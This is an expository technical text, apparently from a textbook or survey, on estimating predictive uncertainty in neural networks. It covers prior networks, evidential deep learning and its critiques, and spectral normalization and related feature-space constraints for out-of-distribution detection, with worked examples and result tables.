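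Treating all parameters alike is a drastic assumption, but estimating the covariance from the wrong data can be worse. Grünefeld and colleagues trained a small language model to sort newsgroup posts into 20 topics and compared different covariances with the one computed from all topic groups. Treating all parameters alike gave a rank correlation of 0.979 with that reference, while covariances computed from a single group of topics gave between 0.920 and 0.962. On small synthetic problems where they could sample from the posterior directly, the rank correlation between their epistemic estimate and the sampled one ranged from 0.44 to 0.99.

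They then tested whether the estimates could predict which answers from four language models were correct. They chose this task over OOD detection because of the linear-classifier argument. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, the epistemic estimate had an AUROC of 0.55, the aleatoric estimate 0.60 and the two combined 0.63. Asking the models whether their own answers were true gave 0.55. On TriviaQA, which tests factual recall, the epistemic estimate was close to chance at 0.52, and asking the models did best at 0.69. A model can be wrong about a fact even when its answer is not sensitive to small changes in its parameters.

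The estimates can be computed 46 to 107 times as fast as the alternatives Grünefeld and colleagues tested, but they do not transfer between models. When the researchers trained a classifier to predict correctness from the estimates of three models and applied it to the fourth, it did no better than chance, and sometimes worse.

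## Predicting a distribution over class probabilities

An ensemble gives only a coarse sample of a second-order distribution, and each member needs its own training run. Other methods train a single network to output the second-order distribution directly, so one forward pass is enough.

### The Dirichlet distribution

Let $\pi = (\pi_1, \dots, \pi_K)$ be the label probabilities for an input. The usual choice for a distribution over $\pi$ is the Dirichlet, which has one positive parameter $\alpha_k$ per class:

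$$\mathrm{Dir}(\pi; \alpha) = \frac{\Gamma(\alpha_0)}{\prod_k \Gamma(\alpha_k)} \prod_{k} \pi_k^{\alpha_k - 1}, \qquad \alpha_0 = \sum_k \alpha_k$$

The gamma function $\Gamma$ extends the factorial to fractions, and the factor in front only makes the density integrate to 1. With three classes, the possible values of $\pi$ form a triangle. Each corner represents certainty about one class, and the centre represents an even split. Dir(1,1,1) is flat, so every point in the triangle is equally likely. Dir(100,100,100) has a narrow peak at the centre, and Dir(100,1,1) has a peak near one corner.

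The parameters work like label counts. Ulmer, Hardmeier and Frellsen (2021) explain in *Prior and Posterior Networks* that starting with parameters $\alpha_k$ and observing $N_k$ labels of each class $k$ gives the parameters $\alpha_k + N_k$. Going from the flat Dir(1,1,1) to Dir(100,100,100) therefore takes 99 labels of each class.

The mean of the Dirichlet, $\alpha_k/\alpha_0$, is the predicted probability of class $k$. The sum $\alpha_0$ is the precision, which determines how tightly the density concentrates around the mean. Every new label raises the precision by one, whatever its class. If a thousand smudges were labelled, half as 1 and half as 7, the mean would stay evenly split between the two classes but the precision would be very high. Precision can therefore measure familiarity separately from ambiguity. The smudge should get an evenly split mean with high precision, and the shoe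 should get low precision.

An ordinary classifier needs almost no change to output a Dirichlet. If $\alpha_k = e^{z_k}$, where $z_k$ is the logit of class $k$, the Dirichlet's mean is the usual softmax. Its precision is the softmax's denominator, which a classifier normally discards.

### Three layers of uncertainty

Malinin and Gales call a network that outputs such a distribution a prior network. They write its prediction as an integral with three layers, where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights and $\mathcal{D}$ for the training data:

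$$P(y \mid x, \mathcal{D}) = \iint \underbrace{P(y \mid \pi)}_{\text{data}}\; \underbrace{p(\pi \mid x, \theta)}_{\text{distributional}}\; \underbrace{p(\theta \mid \mathcal{D})}_{\text{model}}\; d\pi\, d\theta$$

The data layer is the uncertainty about the label that remains when $\pi$ is known. The distributional layer is the uncertainty about $\pi$ for a given input when the weights are known, and the model layer is the uncertainty about the weights. An ordinary Bayesian neural network has no distributional layer, because each setting of its weights gives exactly one $\pi$ for that input.

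Averaging over $\pi$ leaves one set of label probabilities per network. If they are even, the user can no longer tell whether the network's Dirichlet was peaked at the centre or flat, and has to go back to comparing several networks. Averaging over $\theta$ instead leaves a distribution over $\pi$, which still separates the smudge from the shoe. However, this distribution no longer shows whether $\pi$ is spread out because each network's Dirichlet was wide or because the networks' Dirichlets peaked in different places. Averaging over both leaves only the final label probabilities, whose entropy measures total uncertainty.

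The integral over the weights is as intractable here as it is for any Bayesian network. Malinin and Gales avoid it by using a single trained network, assuming that enough data and regularization make this adequate. Ulmer and colleagues point out that this gives up the estimate of epistemic uncertainty that comes from a distribution over weights. A single prior network represents only data and distributional uncertainty.

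### Measuring the spread

The entropy split works for a Dirichlet as it does for an ensemble, with the average over models replaced by an average over $\pi$. The mutual information between the label and $\pi$ has a closed form:

$$I = -\sum_k \frac{\alpha_k}{\alpha_0}\left(\ln\frac{\alpha_k}{\alpha_0} - \psi(\alpha_k + 1) + \psi(\alpha_0 + 1)\right)$$

Here $\psi$ is the digamma function, the derivative of $\ln \Gamma$. For whole numbers $n > m$, the difference $\psi(n+1) - \psi(m+1)$ is $\frac{1}{m+1} + \dots + \frac{1}{n}$.

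Dir(1,1,1) and Dir(100,100,100) both predict one third for each class, so both have a predictive entropy of $\ln 3$, or 1.0986 nats. For Dir(1,1,1), the average entropy of $\pi$ is 1/2 + 1/3 = 0.8333, which leaves a mutual information of 0.2653. For Dir(100,100,100), the average entropy is 1/101 + 1/102 + … + 1/300 = 1.0953, which leaves a mutual information of 0.0033.

Malinin and Gales also use differential entropy, $-\int p(\pi)\ln p(\pi)\,d\pi$, which measures how widely the density itself spreads. It can be negative, and it is highest for the flat Dirichlet. The table adds a clear digit for comparison, with all values in nats:

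| Image | Dirichlet | Predictive entropy | Mutual information | Differential entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| clear digit | (100, 1, 1) | 0.110 | 0.008 | −7.25 |
| smudge | (100, 100, 100) | 1.099 | 0.003 | −4.52 |
| shoe | (1, 1, 1) | 1.099 | 0.265 | −0.69 |

Predictive entropy cannot separate the smudge from the shoe, but mutual information and differential entropy can. However, these two measures differ on which distributions are most uncertain. When the parameters fall below 1, the density concentrates at the corners of the triangle, as if several confident hypotheses contradicted each other. Dir(0.5,0.5,0.5) has a mutual information of 0.432, well above the flat Dirichlet's, but a lower differential entropy of −1.16. Mutual information therefore rates conflict as more uncertain than ignorance, which Wimmer and colleagues criticized and which causes problems in training.

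### Training a prior network

Cross-entropy, the usual training loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives to the correct label, so it depends only on the mean of the Dirichlet. Adding 4.6 to every logit turns Dir(1,1,1) into Dir(100,100,100) without changing the loss for any label, so cross-entropy alone does not determine the precision.

Malinin and Gales instead train the network towards explicit targets. For an ID image the target is a sharp Dirichlet near the corner of the correct class, with parameters $\hat\alpha$. For an OOD image it is the flat Dirichlet, with every parameter equal to 1. The loss is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between target and output, averaged over each group:

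$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{ID}}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\mathrm{Dir}(\pi;\hat\alpha)\,\|\,p(\pi \mid x,\theta))\big] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{OOD}}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\mathrm{Dir}(\pi;\mathbf{1})\,\|\,p(\pi \mid x,\theta))\big]$$

The user chooses the precision of the sharp target. Malinin and Gales used 1,000 for handwritten digits and 100 for CIFAR-10. They also moved a little of the target's probability from the correct class to the others, because a target exactly at the corner is hard to optimize towards. For CIFAR-10, they added cross-entropy as a second loss on the in-distribution images.

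The second term requires OOD images during training, and no sample can represent every kind of unfamiliar input. For the digits, Malinin and Gales used a simple statistical model to generate images at the edge of the training data. For CIFAR-10, they used images from CIFAR-100.

These targets train the network to output a precision that distinguishes the ID images from the chosen OOD images, but not one that is lower for rare ID images. For example, a 7 in a style that appears only twice in the training set gets the same target as a 7 in a common style.

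### The 2018 experiments

Malinin and Gales compared prior networks with an ordinary network and with Monte Carlo dropout. They tested the digit network on 15,000 handwritten characters from Omniglot, a collection of many alphabets. They tested the CIFAR-10 network on the house numbers of SVHN and on two collections of photographs, LSUN and TinyImageNet. The AUROCs were:

| ID set | OOD set | Ordinary network, entropy | Dropout, entropy | Dropout, mutual information | Prior network, differential entropy |
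|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Omniglot | 0.988 | 0.992 | 0.993 | 1.000 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.908 | 0.906 | 0.837 | 0.985 |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 0.914 | 0.909 | 0.893 | 0.946 |
| CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet | 0.887 | 0.892 | 0.869 | 0.946 |

The prior networks did best in every comparison, though their classification error rose slightly, from 0.4% to 0.6% on digits and from 8.0% to 8.5% on CIFAR-10. But only the prior networks were trained on any OOD images, and the CIFAR-100 photographs used for this have more in common with TinyImageNet than the baselines' training data did. It is unclear how much of the gain came from the Dirichlet and how much from the extra images. The prior network's plain predictive entropy did almost as well as its differential entropy (0.982 against 0.985 on SVHN), so the precision added little.

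Malinin and Gales attributed this to the lack of ambiguous images in both datasets. They tested this explanation by adding noise with a standard deviation of 3, on pixel values between −1 and 1, to the digit task during training and testing. The AUROC fell to 0.584 for the ordinary network's entropy and 0.791 for dropout's mutual information, but stayed at 0.998 for the prior network's differential entropy. This is the best evidence in the paper that a network can distinguish ambiguous inputs from unfamiliar ones. The prior network's mutual information had an AUROC of 0.223, far below chance, because it was usually higher for the noisy digits than for the Omniglot characters.

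High precision also doesn't mean that the prediction is right. When Malinin and Gales used the scores to find misclassified digits, the maximum probability had an AUROC of 0.990, while differential entropy had only 0.929. In another test, differential entropy separated the training digits from the OOD set SEMEION almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.997, even though SEMEION also consists of handwritten digits, but with no margin around them.

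### Reversing the divergence

The failure of mutual information on noisy digits probably comes from the direction of the KL divergence. Malinin and Gales (2019), in *Reverse KL-Divergence Training of Prior Networks*, traced the problem to how training handles ambiguous images. Each training image has only one label, so if half of a group of similar smudges are labeled 1 and half are labeled 7, half of the targets peak in one corner and half in the other. The original loss, the forward divergence, is large wherever the targets have density and the output has almost none, so the output must cover both corners. A single Dirichlet can do this only if its parameters are below 1.

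The reverse divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(\text{output}\,\|\,\text{target})$, swaps the two distributions and is large where the output has density and the target has almost none. Averaged over the labels, it is lowest at a Dirichlet whose parameters are the average of the targets' parameters. With two classes and the targets (101, 1) and (1, 101), the best outputs for an evenly labelled smudge work out as follows:

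| Output | Parameters | Precision | Mutual information | Differential entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smudge, forward divergence | (0.21, 0.21) | 0.42 | 0.457 | −1.92 |
| Smudge, reverse divergence | (51, 51) | 102 | 0.005 | −1.59 |
| Shoe, either divergence | (1, 1) | 2 | 0.193 | 0 |

Under the forward divergence, the smudge gets a lower precision than the shoe and more than twice its mutual information, but its differential entropy is lower. That would explain how one measure could score 0.223 and the other 0.998 on the same noisy digits. Malinin and Gales saw the same pattern on artificial data with three overlapping classes. The forward divergence gave higher mutual information along the class boundaries than outside the data, and the reverse divergence corrected this.

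The change also improved accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the forward version without cross-entropy as a second loss had an error rate of 14.7%, compared with 7.5% for the reverse version and 8.0% for an ordinary network. For OOD detection, Malinin and Gales scored images by mutual information and compared the results with those of an ensemble of five networks. The OOD training images came from CIFAR-100 for the CIFAR-10 networks and from TinyImageNet for the CIFAR-100 networks. Malinin and Gales reported no results for the forward version on CIFAR-100.

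| ID set | OOD test set | Ensemble | Forward | Reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.895 | 0.978 | 0.982 |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 0.932 | 0.916 | 0.957 |
| CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet | 0.903 | 0.924 | 0.957 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 0.789 | – | 0.848 |
| CIFAR-100 | LSUN | 0.856 | – | 1.000 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 0.765 | – | 0.578 |

The last two rows come from the same prior network. It separated LSUN from its training distribution perfectly but did little better than chance on CIFAR-10. The ensemble did much better on CIFAR-10, even though it had seen no OOD images. Malinin and Gales blame the prior network's poor result on the classifier and the choice of OOD training images, and do not blame the loss. They may well be right, but a user rarely knows in advance which unfamiliar images will turn up, so it is a serious weakness that the method depends on which OOD images it is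 trained on.

### Evidential deep learning

Evidential deep learning needs no OOD set. Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir (2018), in *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty*, replaced the softmax with an output that cannot be negative, such as a ReLU. They treat this output as the evidence $e_k$ for each class and set $\alpha_k = e_k + 1$, so a network that finds no evidence returns the flat Dirichlet. With $S$ for the precision, the belief in each class and the overall uncertainty are

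$$b_k = \frac{e_k}{S}, \qquad u = \frac{K}{S}, \qquad u + \sum_k b_k = 1$$

With ten classes and no evidence, $S$ is 10 and the uncertainty $u$ is 1. If the evidence for one class is 40 and the rest is zero, $S$ is 50, the belief in that class is 0.8 and $u$ is 0.2.

The loss is the squared error between the one-hot label $y$ (1 for the correct class and 0 for the others) and $\pi$, averaged over the Dirichlet. With $\hat\pi_k = \alpha_k/S$ for the mean, it equals

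$$\sum_k (y_k - \hat\pi_k)^2 + \frac{\hat\pi_k(1-\hat\pi_k)}{S+1}$$

The first term is the error of the mean prediction, and the second is the variance of the Dirichlet, which shrinks as evidence accumulates. Sensoy and colleagues also tried two logarithmic losses, but these produced excessively high beliefs and less stable results.

The regularizer penalizes only evidence for incorrect classes. It removes the evidence for the correct class, then penalizes the KL divergence between the remaining Dirichlet and the flat one. The weight of the penalty, $\lambda$, rises from 0 to 1 over the first ten passes through the training data, so that the network does not settle on the flat Dirichlet before it has learned to classify.

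Sensoy and colleagues trained one network on digits and tested it on letters, and trained another on five classes of CIFAR-10 and tested it on the other five. On the unfamiliar images, both networks had predictive entropy closer to the maximum than dropout, a deep ensemble and several Bayesian networks did. Their accuracy was close to the other methods', at 99.3% on digits and 83% on the five CIFAR-10 training classes. The comparison used predictive entropy because the other methods have no $u$, so the results don't show whether $u$ distinguishes ambiguous inputs from unfamiliar ones.

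Davies, Cerutti and colleagues (2023), in *Knowledge from Uncertainty in Evidential Deep Learning*, suspected that the regularizer removes evidence wherever classes overlap, which would mix aleatoric uncertainty into the precision. A small calculation supports them. In a two-class problem, a smudge might be labeled 1 half of the time and 7 the other half. Whichever label it has, evidence for the other class counts as misleading. With $\lambda = 1$, the expected loss is lowest at about Dir(1.12, 1.12), which gives $u = 0.89$. This makes the smudge almost as uncertain as an input with no evidence, however many smudges the training set contains. For a clear 7 that always has the same label, evidence can grow without limit and $u$ goes to 0.

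Davies and colleagues also tested their suspicion on digits and on several text datasets. The network assigned lower precision to classes it misclassified more often. On some text tasks the effect was so strong that a simple model could predict the class from the precision alone as accurately as the network did. The effect was weak or absent in networks trained with OOD samples, including prior networks.

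### What labels cannot teach

Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022), in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation*, object in principle to learning a second-order distribution by minimizing a loss on labels. Ordinary classifiers can learn label probabilities by minimizing a proper loss because labels are samples from the true probabilities. Learning a second-order distribution the same way would require samples of the class probabilities $\pi$. No such samples can exist, because the true $\pi$ for a given input is a fixed value, and the spread of the second-order distribution describes only what the learner does not know about it.

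They then show that when a convex loss, such as the squared error, is averaged over the second-order distribution, as in evidential deep learning, the best prediction is a single point, which amounts to complete certainty about $\pi$. This is because the loss at the average $\pi$ is never higher than the average loss, and is usually lower. In the evidential loss, the difference between the two is the variance term, which goes to zero as the precision grows.

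Bengs and colleagues illustrate this with a coin. After five heads and five tails, the averaged loss is lowest with all the density at one half, just as it is after 500 of each. A Bayesian who starts from a flat Dirichlet would be much less certain in the first case. The evidential regularizer prevents infinite certainty, but it doesn't restore the dependence on the amount of data:

| Tosses | Precision, Bayesian | Precision, averaged loss alone | Precision, with evidential regularizer |
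|---|---|---|---|
| 5 heads, 5 tails | 12 | unlimited | 2.24 |
| 500 heads, 500 tails | 1,002 | unlimited | 2.24 |

The last column follows from the smudge calculation, because an evenly labelled smudge is the same problem as a fair coin. The regularizer adds one penalty for every training example, so adding data doesn't change the balance between penalty and loss. Bayesian inference also minimizes an averaged loss plus a divergence from a prior, but it counts the prior only once, so more data gradually outweigh it. Bengs and colleagues conclude that learning at this level needs a prior and that the prior will influence the amount of epistemic uncertainty, and they see no objectively correct amount for a loss to recover.

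Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues extended the criticism to regression and count data in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (2024). They define a reference distribution that a method should estimate to represent epistemic uncertainty in the frequentist sense, and compare it with the distributions the losses produce. *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?* (2024) summarizes their three main theorems. If the loss applies to the average prediction, many second-order distributions minimize it equally well, which is the problem cross-entropy had with Dir(1,1,1) and Dir(100,100,100). If the loss is averaged over the predictions and has no regularizer, the distribution that minimizes it puts all its mass on a single point, as with the coin. With a regularizer, there is always some weight $\lambda$ for which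 the result differs from the reference distribution.

The third theorem is weaker than the other two because it doesn't rule out that another $\lambda$ gives the right answer. But a user would already need to know the reference distribution to find that $\lambda$.

### Ranking without a faithful scale

Most of these objections concern the size of the uncertainty, but an OOD detector only needs to rank inputs correctly, as Jürgens and colleagues acknowledge. Most researchers who report good results with evidential methods use the scores for ranking and do not interpret their values. The coupling that Davies and colleagues found is more damaging for detection, because it can rank a smudge and a shoe in the wrong order.

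Ulmer and colleagues trained a single evidential network, a deep ensemble of 50 networks and a dropout model on measurements of iris flowers from three species. For a flower in the region where two species overlap, the evidential network put its density between those two. For a point far from all three groups, its density was almost uniform, while the ensemble and dropout model still gave two of the species higher probability. The example has only three test points and two measurements per flower, so it shows the intended behaviour but not how often it occurs. In 2026, Hofman and colleagues found that evidential deep learning was among the worst far-OOD detectors on ImageNet.

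The fixes add information that the labels lack. A later version of evidential deep learning generates its own OOD samples by compressing training images into short codes, adding noise to the codes and decoding them. It tunes the noise so that the noisy codes still look real but the decoded images do not. This removes the need to choose an OOD dataset, but the generated samples still determine where the network learns to be uncertain. Posterior networks instead compute the precision from an estimate of the training data's density.

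The *Mirage* paper proposes restoring model uncertainty by keeping a distribution over the weights as well as over $\pi$. This brings back the third layer of the integral, so the precision no longer has to represent uncertainty about the weights. But it also requires more computation, and saving computation was a major reason for using a single network.

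## Keeping different inputs apart in feature space

A single network can give an image of a shoe a lower precision than an image of a 7 only if the two images have different features. The later layers receive only the features, so two inputs with the same features get the same logits and the same Dirichlet distribution. Any distance or density computed from the features is also the same for both. Several methods therefore constrain how a network computes its features to keep different inputs apart.

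### Feature collapse

Handwritten 7s vary in slant and stroke thickness, but cross-entropy training does not penalize a network for giving thick and thin 7s identical features, and doing so may even make the classes easier to separate. Postels, Segu and colleagues (2022) note in *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* that classifiers can learn to discard much of their input this way. An OOD input that differs from the training data only in the discarded information then gets the same features as an ID input, which researchers call feature collapse.

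Suppose each input has two coordinates. The first is close to −2 in class A and close to 2 in class B, while the second lies between −1 and 1 in both classes. A network with the single feature $h(x) = x_1$ classifies every training point correctly. The point (2, 50) is far from all the training data, but its feature is 2, which is typical of class B. No score computed from this feature can distinguish the point from ordinary class B inputs, and the networks in an ensemble would agree on it if none of them used the second coordinate. A second feature, $0.1x_2$, would separate the point from the training data, because its value is 5 for the new point and between −0.1 and 0.1 for the training points.

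Liu, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness*, saw something similar in a 12-layer network trained on two-dimensional points. Although the output layer measured distance from the training data, it did so only in feature space, and the network's uncertainty still depended strongly on a point's distance from the class boundary. They think the hidden layers had probably discarded information that the classification didn't need. When they constrained the hidden layers, the uncertainty followed the distance from the training data.

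### The bi-Lipschitz inequality

The constraint is an inequality that should hold for every pair of inputs $x$ and $x'$, where $h$ maps an input to its features:

$$L_1\|x-x'\| \;\le\; \|h(x)-h(x')\| \;\le\; L_2\|x-x'\|, \qquad 0 < L_1 \le L_2$$

The lower bound prevents feature collapse. With $L_1 = 0.1$, the features of (2, 50) and (2, 0) must be at least 5 apart. The upper bound prevents a small change to the input from moving the features far. Without it, a little noise could move the features of a familiar 7 far from those of all the training digits, and a detector would flag the 7 as out-of-distribution.

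Many image networks are built from residual blocks, which make the inequality fairly easy to enforce. A residual block adds a correction to its input, $h(x) = x + g(x)$, where the branch $g$ contains the trained layers. Suppose $g$ has Lipschitz constant $c$, meaning that it changes by at most $c\|x-x'\|$ between the two inputs. The difference between the outputs is

$$h(x)-h(x') = (x-x') + \big(g(x)-g(x')\big)$$

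The second bracket can lengthen the first by at most $c\|x-x'\|$ and can cancel at most that much of it. By the triangle inequality,

$$(1-c)\,\|x-x'\| \;\le\; \|h(x)-h(x')\| \;\le\; (1+c)\,\|x-x'\|$$

If $c$ is below 1, the block cannot map two different inputs to the same output. The factors multiply when blocks follow one another, so ten blocks change a distance by a factor between $(1-c)^{10}$ and $(1+c)^{10}$:

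| $c$ | Smallest factor | Largest factor |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.35 | 2.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 58 |
| 0.9 | 0.0000000001 | 613 |

At $c = 0.9$ the inequality still holds, but it is too loose to rule out feature collapse in practice. Ten blocks could stretch the first coordinate of the earlier example by a factor of 613 and shrink the second by a factor of ten billion.

A small $c$ gives a guarantee but keeps each block close to the identity function, which limits what the network can learn. Kinoshita and Toyoizumi (2024), in *A provable control of sensitivity of neural networks through a direct parameterization*, point out that a stack of such blocks cannot represent the function $y = -x$. In one dimension, this is because every block with $c$ below 1 is an increasing function, and a chain of increasing functions is also increasing.

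### Spectral normalization

To keep $c$ small, one has to limit how much the layers inside the branch stretch distances. A layer that multiplies its input by a matrix $W$ stretches distances by at most a factor of $W$'s largest singular value, its spectral norm. ReLU units never stretch distances. The branch's constant is therefore at most the product of its layers' spectral norms, provided no other operation rescales the signal.

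Spectral normalization estimates this norm by power iteration. It starts with a random vector $v$ of length 1 and takes the length of $Wv$ as the estimate $\hat\lambda$. It then multiplies $Wv$ by the transpose $W^\top$, rescales the result to length 1 and uses it as the next $v$. Before rescaling, each round multiplies the part of $v$ along each singular direction by the square of that direction's singular value, so $v$ soon lies almost entirely along the direction with the largest value. If $W$ stretches one coordinate by 3 and the other by 0.5, and $v$ starts with equal parts of both, the first estimate is 2.15 and the second is 2.999.

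If the estimate exceeds a chosen bound $b$, the method replaces $W$ with $bW/\hat\lambda$. It repeats this check after every training update, usually computing the estimate with one round of power iteration. One round is often enough because the weights change little between updates, so the vector from the previous update points in nearly the right direction. But the estimate can never exceed the true norm, so a rescaled layer's norm may be above the bound. With the first estimate of 2.15 and a bound of 0.9, the example layer would still stretch distances by a factor of up to 1.26.

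This method depends on the residual connection, because the unchanged copy of $x$ in each residual block provides the lower bound. An upper limit on the weights does not provide one by itself, since a plain layer with all its weights at zero satisfies any limit and maps every input to the same features.

Working layer by layer also makes the bounds loose. Suppose one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next layer does the opposite. Together they leave the input unchanged, but the product of their norms is 4. Kinoshita and Toyoizumi measured this looseness by fitting the function $y = 50x$ with networks whose Lipschitz constant they capped. A cap of 50 should be enough, but the network with spectral normalization fitted the function only when the cap reached about 100. Users can't easily check a trained network either, because estimating its true constants is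 NP-hard.

In practice, exact singular values for convolutional layers require too much computation, so implementations approximate them. Batch normalization, which rescales the signal between layers, can also undo the limit on the weights. Of the methods that Postels and colleagues implemented, only one extended spectral normalization to batch normalization layers.

### The gradient penalty

A gradient penalty adds a term to the training loss instead of changing the weights directly. The two-sided version is

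$$\lambda\,\big(\|\nabla_x h(x)\|_F - 1\big)^2$$

where $\nabla_x h(x)$ contains the slope of every feature with respect to every input coordinate, and the Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of their squares. The penalty discourages features that react too little to the input as well as features that react too much.

The gradient penalty works with any architecture, but it doesn't guarantee the bound. Training can trade some penalty for a better fit, and the loss applies only at the training inputs, whereas the detector needs the bound to hold away from them. Even a penalty of zero doesn't rule out collapse. A network with the single feature $h(x) = x_1$ has gradient (1, 0), whose norm is 1, so its penalty is zero even though it discards the second coordinate. Liu and colleagues add that the penalty suits residual networks poorly, because it can push the branch $g$ towards zero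 and leave a block that only copies its input.

The gradient penalty is also the more expensive of the two. It requires differentiating the gradients themselves, which roughly doubles the work of backpropagation for every image in a batch. Spectral normalization adds about as much work as passing one more image through the weight layers at each update. Postels and colleagues timed several methods on CIFAR-10 with the same network and hardware. DUQ and SNGP are methods whose output layers measure distance in feature space, while DDU, the method of Mukhoti and colleagues, and MIR fit a density to the features. Times are in milliseconds per image:

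| Method | Constraint on the features | Training | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | none | 1.14 | 0.36 |
| DUQ | gradient penalty | 3.68 | 0.35 |
| SNGP | spectral normalization | 2.47 | 0.44 |
| DDU | spectral normalization | 2.26 | 0.49 |
| MIR | reconstruction | 1.34 | 0.55 |

The times include each method's own output layer or density model, so the constraint doesn't account for all of the difference. Prediction stays fast in every case, whereas Monte Carlo dropout with ten passes took 5.17 milliseconds per image.

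### Bounds above 1

The derivation requires a branch constant below 1, but practitioners often set the bound on each layer much higher. For SNGP, Hofman and colleagues used a bound of 6.0 in their 2026 benchmark, with one round of power iteration per update. If each branch has a single layer, $c$ can be as high as 6, which makes the lower factor $1 - 6 = -5$. A distance can't be negative, so the lower bound excludes nothing. The upper factor over ten blocks is $7^{10}$, or about 280 million. With two layers in each branch, $c$ could be as high as 36.

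Liu and colleagues made the bound adjustable because dropout and batch normalization also rescale the branch, so the best setting depends on the architecture. Postels and colleagues searched values from 1 to 15 for SNGP and DDU on digits and chose 6 for both. However, they selected the value with the lowest validation loss, which measures how well a model classifies familiar images but doesn't measure how it handles unfamiliar ones.

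Spectral normalization still seems to help detection. Liu and colleagues compared SNGP with a version without spectral normalization on four pairs of image datasets and one language task, and SNGP was better at detection in all five. The residual-block bound cannot explain this improvement if the networks don't meet its conditions.

Smith, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Can convolutional ResNets approximately preserve input distances?*, found another gap between the theory and the networks. A function that maps its inputs to fewer dimensions cannot be bi-Lipschitz, whatever its weights. For example, if a network reduces a 784-pixel digit image to 100 features, there are at least 684 independent directions at every image in which a small step leaves the features almost unchanged.

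Smith and colleagues show how to exploit this by taking a small step of length $\epsilon$ in one of those directions, recomputing the directions at the new image, and repeating without doubling back. Each step changes the features by an amount proportional to $\epsilon^2$. If the steps are a tenth as long, covering the same distance takes ten times as many, but the total change in the features is ten times smaller. Two images a fixed distance apart can therefore have features that are arbitrarily close.

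Liu and colleagues had written that a network can roughly preserve distances even after a large reduction in dimension. This claim is compatible with the theorem if the two concern different sets of inputs. The theorem covers all possible inputs, but natural images occupy only a small part of pixel space, and a map to fewer dimensions can preserve distances within that part. The difference matters for OOD detection because an unfamiliar input may lie outside the part where distances are preserved.

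### Why coarse differences may survive

Smith and colleagues then ask which differences between images are preserved by the network. Convolutional networks shrink an image in steps that amount to filtering it and then keeping only every second pixel in each direction, which can destroy fine patterns. If an image consists of vertical black and white stripes one pixel wide, keeping every second column leaves a plain black or plain white image. A gradual change from a dark top to a bright bottom survives. The smaller image can represent only the lower part of the original frequency range, and after two such steps, only the lowest quarter.

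The residual blocks must also preserve these coarse, low-frequency differences before the image shrinks. Convolutions and batch normalization treat each frequency separately. ReLU units mix frequencies, but Smith and colleagues prove that if the difference between two images is mostly coarse, the mixing can only reduce its coarse part. The residual branch is then a contraction for coarse differences, as it was for all differences in the original derivation, and the unchanged copy of the input again provides a lower bound. Since shrinking the image leaves coarse content intact, the bound still holds afterward.

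This would explain why a detector can tell shoes from digits, which differ in overall shape, but it doesn't guarantee that the detector can recognize near-OOD inputs that differ mainly in fine texture. The proof still requires a branch constant below 1, and it requires the difference between the two images to stay mostly coarse in every layer before the network shrinks them. Smith and colleagues have not proved that the difference stays coarse, and they doubt that anyone could without further assumptions. In their experiments, however, their broader conclusions appear to hold under the looser settings that people use in practice.

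Kinoshita and Toyoizumi instead designed a network that satisfies the inequality by construction and has only two numbers to set. They train a convex function $F$ whose slope rises at a rate of at least $1/\beta$, and compute the output for an input $x$ as

$$f(x) = \arg\max_y \big\{\langle y, x\rangle - F(y)\big\} + \alpha x$$

At the maximum, $x$ equals the slope of $F$ at $y$. Because that slope rises at a rate of at least $1/\beta$, $y$ can change at most $\beta$ times as fast as $x$. Since $y$ never moves in the opposite direction to $x$, adding $\alpha x$ to it ensures that the sum changes at least $\alpha$ times as fast as $x$. Distances therefore change by a factor between $\alpha$ and $\alpha + \beta$. This network fitted $y = 50x$ once the cap reached 50.

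The method must solve an optimization problem for every input, though the problem is well-behaved and has a single solution. The basic version also needs as many output dimensions as input dimensions, as Smith and colleagues' theorem requires, and it can represent only the gradients of convex functions. Kinoshita and Toyoizumi report that the method improves on earlier methods of uncertainty estimation.

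### Distance in pixels and distance in meaning

Even a perfect guarantee would preserve the wrong distances if it compared inputs by their pixel values. Suppose a 1 is a vertical line 20 pixels long and one pixel wide, with ink at 1 and background at 0. Moving it one pixel to the side changes 40 pixels, so the distance from the original is $\sqrt{40}$, or about 6.3. Adding a six-pixel bar at the top of the original turns it into a 7, but the distance is only $\sqrt{6}$, or about 2.4, so the 7 counts as more similar to the original than the shifted 1 does.

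Liu and colleagues reply that the two bounds together usually lead the network to preserve meaningful distances. The upper bound limits how far meaningless pixel changes can move the features, while the lower bound ensures that meaningful changes still move them. But their argument uses a distance between inputs that already reflects meaning, whereas spectral normalization works with distances between pixel values. Under tight bounds, the shifted 1 must stay well away from the original. With looser bounds, training can shrink the effect of the shift and enlarge the effect of the bar, but it can also shrink a difference that would have revealed an unfamiliar input.

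### Informative features

Another family of methods requires only that the features retain information about the input, without using a distance. Postels and colleagues tested two such methods that add a second task to classification.

MIR adds a decoder, a small network that tries to rebuild the image from its features during training. If the features omit the stroke thickness, the decoder cannot reproduce it and the loss rises. DCU uses contrastive training, in which the network receives altered copies of each image and learns to produce similar features for copies of the same image and different features for different images. This takes much more computation because it needs large batches to compare enough different images. The choice of alterations also matters, because if the copies differ in colour, for example, training encourages the network to ignore colour. Other methods encourage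 the features to spread out, or use invertible networks, which cannot lose information before the final classification.

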